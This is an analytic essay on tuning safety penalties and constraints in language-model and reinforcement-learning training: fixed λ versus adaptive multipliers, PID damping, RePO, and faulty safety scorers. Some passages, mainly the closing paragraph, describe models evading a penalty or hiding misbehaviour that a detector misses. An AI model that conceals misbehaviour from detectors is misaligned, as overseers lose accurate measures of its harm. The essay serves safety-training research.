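Searching on a small model first would save much more, if the best strength carried over to a larger one. If the cost of a run is proportional to model size, ten runs on a 1-billion-parameter model cost as much as one run on a 10-billion-parameter model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, provide an encouraging example. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning problems, which made the models answer more harmful requests. Their penalty discourages changes along an internal direction that separates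 refusal from compliance. They used the same weight, 0.5, for two sizes:

| Model size | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After, without the penalty | After, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

The weight worked for both models, but this was not a controlled test of transfer. The two models had different learning rates, batch sizes and lengths of training, and each result comes from one seed. The penalty also covered different layers. Five layers were enough for the larger model. In the smaller one, a penalty on seven layers failed because the change persisted in later layers, and Zhu and colleagues had to extend it to 14. The larger model became less safe when the penalty was extended beyond the recommended range of layers.

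Neither of two fine-tuning runs at 14 billion parameters made the model less safe, so the penalty had no loss of safety to correct. A search on a small model can therefore tune the penalty to fix a problem that the large model doesn't have. It could presumably also miss a problem that only the large model has.

Other results cast doubt on direct transfer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and reports that how far a model drifts from the original during successful training depends on its size. The largest model trained stably with little drift. Since the KL penalty controls that drift, its best strength may depend on size too. In unlearning, Ataee and Triantafillou found that settings that changed an 8-billion-parameter model did almost nothing to a 32-billion-parameter one, though the two also came from different families.

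Researchers have studied transfer more closely for weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. A technique called μP scales the learning rate so that a value tuned on a narrow network also works on a wider one. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) argues that weight decay needs its own rule for scaling with width.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that learning rates transfer less reliably as weight decay gets stronger, and suggests that this happens because total decay grows with model width. When developers lengthen training in proportion to model size, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of steps, so the same decay per step adds up to about four times as much in total. Reducing the decay per step to compensate made the best learning rate more stable across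 widths, but the curves around it still changed shape, and the right rule for adjusting it remains an open question. Safety fine-tuning often uses a similar number of steps for every model size, so this problem may be smaller there.

The ratio between the two slopes is more likely to transfer between models than λ itself, because it accounts for differences in scale. A developer could tune that ratio on a small model, convert it into a λ for the large one, and train the large model with λ set to zero, a third of the predicted value, the predicted value, and three times that value. These four runs wouldn't replace the full procedure, but they would show whether the predicted λ is on a plateau or near a point where the trend reverses.

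## Would a constraint work better than a fixed penalty?

Developers often have a clearer idea of how much harm they can accept than of how much task performance a unit of harm is worth. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit ε and looks for the lowest task loss L among models whose penalty P is at most ε. The training algorithm adjusts λ as it runs. Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use constrained training whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

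One of their reasons is accountability. If a developer loosens a limit from 1% harmful answers to 3%, anyone can see that the requirement has changed. Lowering λ from 5 to 3 can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Another reason is training time. They needed seven runs to find a fixed penalty for their digit network, while constrained training of that network takes less than 2% longer per run and can meet the target in a single run. They also show that no fixed penalty can meet some targets.

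### A target that no fixed penalty reaches

Their example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. Here cos x plays the part of the task loss and sin x the part of harm. Take ε = 0.5. As x increases, the loss falls and harm rises, so the best permitted point is x = π/6, where harm is exactly 0.5 and the loss is 0.87. A fixed penalty minimises cos x + λ sin x instead:

| λ | Sum at x = 0 (no harm) | Sum at x = π/6 (the solution) | Sum at x = π/2 (most harm) |
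|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 |

No value of λ gives the solution the lowest sum, because the sum is always shaped like a hill and its lowest point is at one end of the range. When λ is below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, which violates the limit. When λ is above 1, it is x = 0, which is safer than necessary and has a higher loss than the solution. The theorem for perfect training still holds, since harm never rises with λ, but harm drops from 1 to 0 in a single jump at λ = 1.

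Theory gives a multiplier for this problem, λ = ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58, at which the slopes of the two terms cancel at the solution, π/6. Fixing λ at that value doesn't help, because π/6 is then a maximum of the combined loss, so minimizing the loss leads away from it.

A fixed penalty fails in this example because it still penalizes harm that is already below the limit. Suppose the penalty is instead λ × max(0, sin x − 0.5), which is zero whenever the limit is met. The sum at π/6 is then 0.87 for every λ, and it is the lowest in the range once λ exceeds about 1.73. A fixed λ can therefore enforce a limit if the penalty applies only to harm above it. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

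Their classifier experiment shows how much easier a multiplier can be to tune. None of 20 fixed penalties gave the target probability of 70%, but when they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable λ, 15 came within 0.1 percentage points of the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five were too small for λ to rise far enough before training ended. In the successful runs, λ finished at about 1.83 to 1.86, between the two fixed penalties whose results had fallen on either side of the target. A fixed penalty of 1.83 might have worked just as well, so the advantage of the adjustable λ here was that it found a suitable value during training. The task was also tiny, with 400 data points and a linear model.

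Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty suits a soft preference or a safety proxy with no obvious threshold, and that fixed penalties are simpler and often good enough after moderate tuning. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, because small batches give noisy estimates of how far the constraint is violated and training can oscillate or diverge. The remedies add more settings, and the simplest version of the constrained method fails on the cosine example.

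### How the multiplier moves

The simplest version repeats two steps. It first measures P and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(P − ε))

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to lower L + λP. The step size η controls how fast λ moves. With a limit of 5%, a measured harm rate of 8% and η = 10, λ rises by 0.3. If the rate then drops to 4%, λ falls by 0.1. λ stops moving only when P equals the limit, or when P is below the limit and λ has reached zero. Setting η = 0 gives a fixed penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

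The trouble is that λ is a running total of past violations, so it is still high when the violations have stopped. Suppose that a multiplier of 2 would hold the harm rate steady. Each unit above 2 lowers the rate by one percentage point per round, and each unit below 2 raises it by one point. λ itself rises by 1 for every point above a limit of 5%, and falls by 1 for every point below it:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
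|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm rate | 7% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Harm rate with damping | 7% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In round 1, the harm rate falls to the limit, but it keeps falling because λ is at 4. By round 4 it has risen back to the limit, and it continues to rise because λ has dropped to 0. The cycle repeats every six rounds. The harm rate averages exactly 5% over a cycle, which meets the limit, but a developer who stops at round 5 gets a model with a harm rate of 7%.

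In the last row, λ also includes the current violation as a separate term, so it jumps to 6 in the first round, falls to 0 in the second, and then stays at 2. The extra term needs a suitable weight, however. The table uses a weight of 1, and with a weight of 2 the harm rate never settles.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of these swings. For a fixed policy, the term λ(P − ε) is a straight line in λ, so choosing the best λ exactly would mean jumping to zero whenever P is below the limit and to the largest permitted value whenever P is above it. The paper's method avoids this all-or-nothing response and searches for λ within a bounded range.

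### Damping the swings

The extra term in the table comes from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the simple update is an integral controller, which acts on the sum of past errors. To make it a PID controller, they added a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising.

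They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the simple update, cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks, and λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The proportional term damped the oscillations, and in one task the derivative term also removed the overshoot. Raising the simple update's step size also reduced the oscillations, but the robots earned less reward because λ swung between extremes.

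Damping also solves the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues found that without it, training either circled the solution or stopped at one end of the range. With a strong proportional term, training reached the solution for all eight limits they tried. The proportional term has the same effect as adding (ρ/2) × (sin x − ε)² to the objective, which is called the augmented Lagrangian method. For ε = 0.5, any ρ above about 1.5 turns the local maximum at π/6 into a local minimum.

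PID control still needs tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the weight on the derivative term in two tasks with a simulated car. In the first task, the best weight was 1, with a violation rate of 50.6%, compared with 99.8% at a weight of 0.001. In the second, the violation rate was above 99% at every weight, and a weight of 1 gave the highest average cost of the three tested. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly steady near their limits.

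A single λ for every situation can make a robot too cautious in open space and still unsafe near an obstacle. A neural network can instead output a separate λ for each situation, but when λ overshoots in one situation, the overshoot spreads to similar ones and makes the oscillations worse. To address this, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a squared penalty that responds to violations immediately, and trains the network towards a calculated target for each λ.

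On eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, this method gave the best overall balance of reward and safety among those compared. A version without the calculated targets oscillated more. The paper's proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the return is concave and the cost is convex as functions of the policy, which is doubtful for a neural network.

An earlier comparison, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), suggests that a fixed penalty can be more robust. It found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could make performance much worse, especially when a network supplied the multipliers. The paper recommends a rate far below the policy's, and its own default was 30 times lower. Its new method, USL, instead multiplies any predicted cost above the limit by a fixed factor κ. A small κ could leave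 the cost too high, but once κ was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical.

As in the modified cosine example, USL's penalty switches off at the limit, so a large κ does not keep pushing the agent to be more cautious. USL also corrects each action just before the agent takes it, which may hide some of the effects of a poor κ. Without that correction, the share of steps in violation rose from 0.63% to 5.05% in a task with a speed limit.

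### What a reversal does to the multiplier

The multiplier update assumes that a larger λ reduces violations. Where there is a reversal, the update would raise λ in response to a violation, the violation would get worse, and λ would rise further. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments tested it directly. Suppose that models trained to completion at each λ have these harm rates:

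| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 10% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

With a 5% limit on the harm rate and a multiplier λ that starts at zero and updates slowly, λ rises to about 1.3 and stays there. If it drifts higher, the harm rate falls below the limit and λ comes back down. The harm rate crosses 5% again at about λ = 3.3. Just above that point, the rate exceeds the limit, so λ rises, which raises the rate further. The simple update is prone to overshoot, and a single large overshoot could carry λ past 3.3.

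With a stricter limit, λ is certain to keep growing. No λ in the table meets a limit of 2%, so λ would rise from the start, pass 2, where the model is safest, and continue to 5 and beyond. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that the constraint can't be satisfied. That would be the correct diagnosis here, but by the time the developer made it, training would have made the model much less safe than it was at λ = 2.

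The risk of a runaway depends on which quantity the developer uses to adjust the multiplier λ. If it is the training penalty P, a runaway can happen only if the optimiser falls short of the optimum, because the theorem for perfect training rules out a reversal. If it is a separate safety test, any cause of a reversal can start a runaway, including overshoot and evasion. But if the developer uses P and the model evades the penalty, P meets the limit and λ stops rising while the harm continues.

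The undamped cosine example provides some indirect evidence. Some of those runs stopped at an end of the range, and one end is x = π/2, where harm is at its maximum. The slope of sin x is zero there, so the penalty does not move x however large λ becomes. With ε = 0.5 and a multiplier step size of 0.3, λ would keep rising by 0.15 per step without reducing harm. An exact optimiser would jump to x = 0 as soon as λ passed 1. This runaway would support only part of the argument, because harm stays constant. Stooke and colleagues support another part. They warn that a large λ can destabilise learning, which is why they rescale each update.

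Developers already cap these quantities. Zhang and colleagues limit the weight on the squared penalty to 5 in their multiplier-network method to keep the gradients from exploding. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) caps λ because it can grow too fast to control. In the paper's method, RePO, λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer and never falls. Language models rarely stop giving unsafe answers altogether, so λ would probably reach the cap in a long enough run. The cap would then act as a fixed penalty that the developer has to choose.

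A cap limits how large λ can get, but λ can still move in the wrong direction. In the table above, a cap of 3 would keep λ away from the second crossing, while a cap of 5 could leave the developer with a harm rate of 10%. To choose between these caps, the developer needs a rough idea of the curve, which requires a coarse sweep of λ.

Another option is to go back to the saved model with the lowest harm rate and hold λ at the value it had then. Resetting λ alone may not be enough, because the heavy penalty may already have damaged features that the model needs for safe behaviour. A brief rise in both λ and the harm rate is weak evidence of a runaway, because the two also rise together for a quarter of every cycle in an ordinary oscillation with a quarter-cycle lag. A more reliable test is to hold λ at two different values, train until the harm rate settles at each, and compare the two rates.

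### Averages that hide severe cases

Limits on harm usually apply to an average. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. A trained scoring model gives safe answers negative scores and unsafe ones positive scores. Peng and colleagues, who developed RePO, point out that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If one answer scores −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

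RePO replaces every negative score with zero before averaging. The same two answers then average 2.5, and training continues to penalise the unsafe one. The team compared RePO on the language model Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also limits average harm:

| Method | Average harm score | Safe answers (learned scorer) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
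| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF and SACPO were both well below the limit on average, yet the same scorer rated about 9% of Safe RLHF's answers and 19% of SACPO's unsafe. RePO's lead on this measure is less convincing because RePO was trained against that scorer. A GPT-4 evaluation, which was more independent and used largely different prompts, also ranked RePO first but rated far fewer answers safe.

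*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty that switches off at the limit, but it averages the scores before replacing negative values with zero. Answers scoring −10 and 5 would incur no penalty because their average is −2.5. The paper acknowledges that this enforces safety only on average, and argues that a limit on every single answer would make training brittle by concentrating on the worst violation. RePO partly avoids this brittleness because it still averages the violations. But if a developer allowed that average to be even slightly above zero, it could again hide a severe violation. One answer scoring 50 among 999 safe ones gives an average of only 0.05.

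Tightening an ordinary limit on average cost to zero is not a reliable solution either. In their 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a balancing task to test three methods that limit an episode's total cost, with the limit set to zero. All three failed to improve at the task and still incurred costs, whereas USL, which applies its limit at each step, learned a reasonable policy with no cost by the end.

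### A limit on a faulty detector

A constraint is only as reliable as the scorer that measures safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples in which Safe RLHF's scorer seems to react to words rather than meaning. In one, the scorer rated an answer unsafe even though it refused to help someone obtain government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical". One likely cause is that the scorer learned mostly from comparisons between answers. Five answers give ten pairs but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so training the scorer to rank one safe answer below another can push the lower-ranked answer's score into the unsafe range.

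The size of this fault is uncertain. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the scorer accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, although human experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe. That is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which a scorer from the same project accepted 90.6% of Safe RLHF's answers. The two teams used different prompts and may have converted scores into verdicts differently.

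False alarms cause more trouble for an adjustable multiplier than for a fixed penalty. If a detector flags 10% of harmless answers and the limit is 5%, a model that gives only harmless answers would still exceed the limit. λ then keeps rising, which increases the pressure on the model to avoid whatever sets off the detector, and that could include the wording of a good refusal. Under a fixed penalty, this pressure stays constant.

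Missed cases have the opposite effect, because λ stops rising too soon. In the earlier example, the detector catches only 10% of concealed misbehaviour. With a limit of 15% on detected misbehaviour, λ would hover around 0.375, where concealed misbehaviour starts to score higher than open misbehaviour, and the model would misbehave every time. A limit of 5% would push λ up to about 7, where good behaviour starts to score higher than concealed misbehaviour. But the developer would need to know how often the detector misses concealed misbehaviour to know that 15% was too loose.
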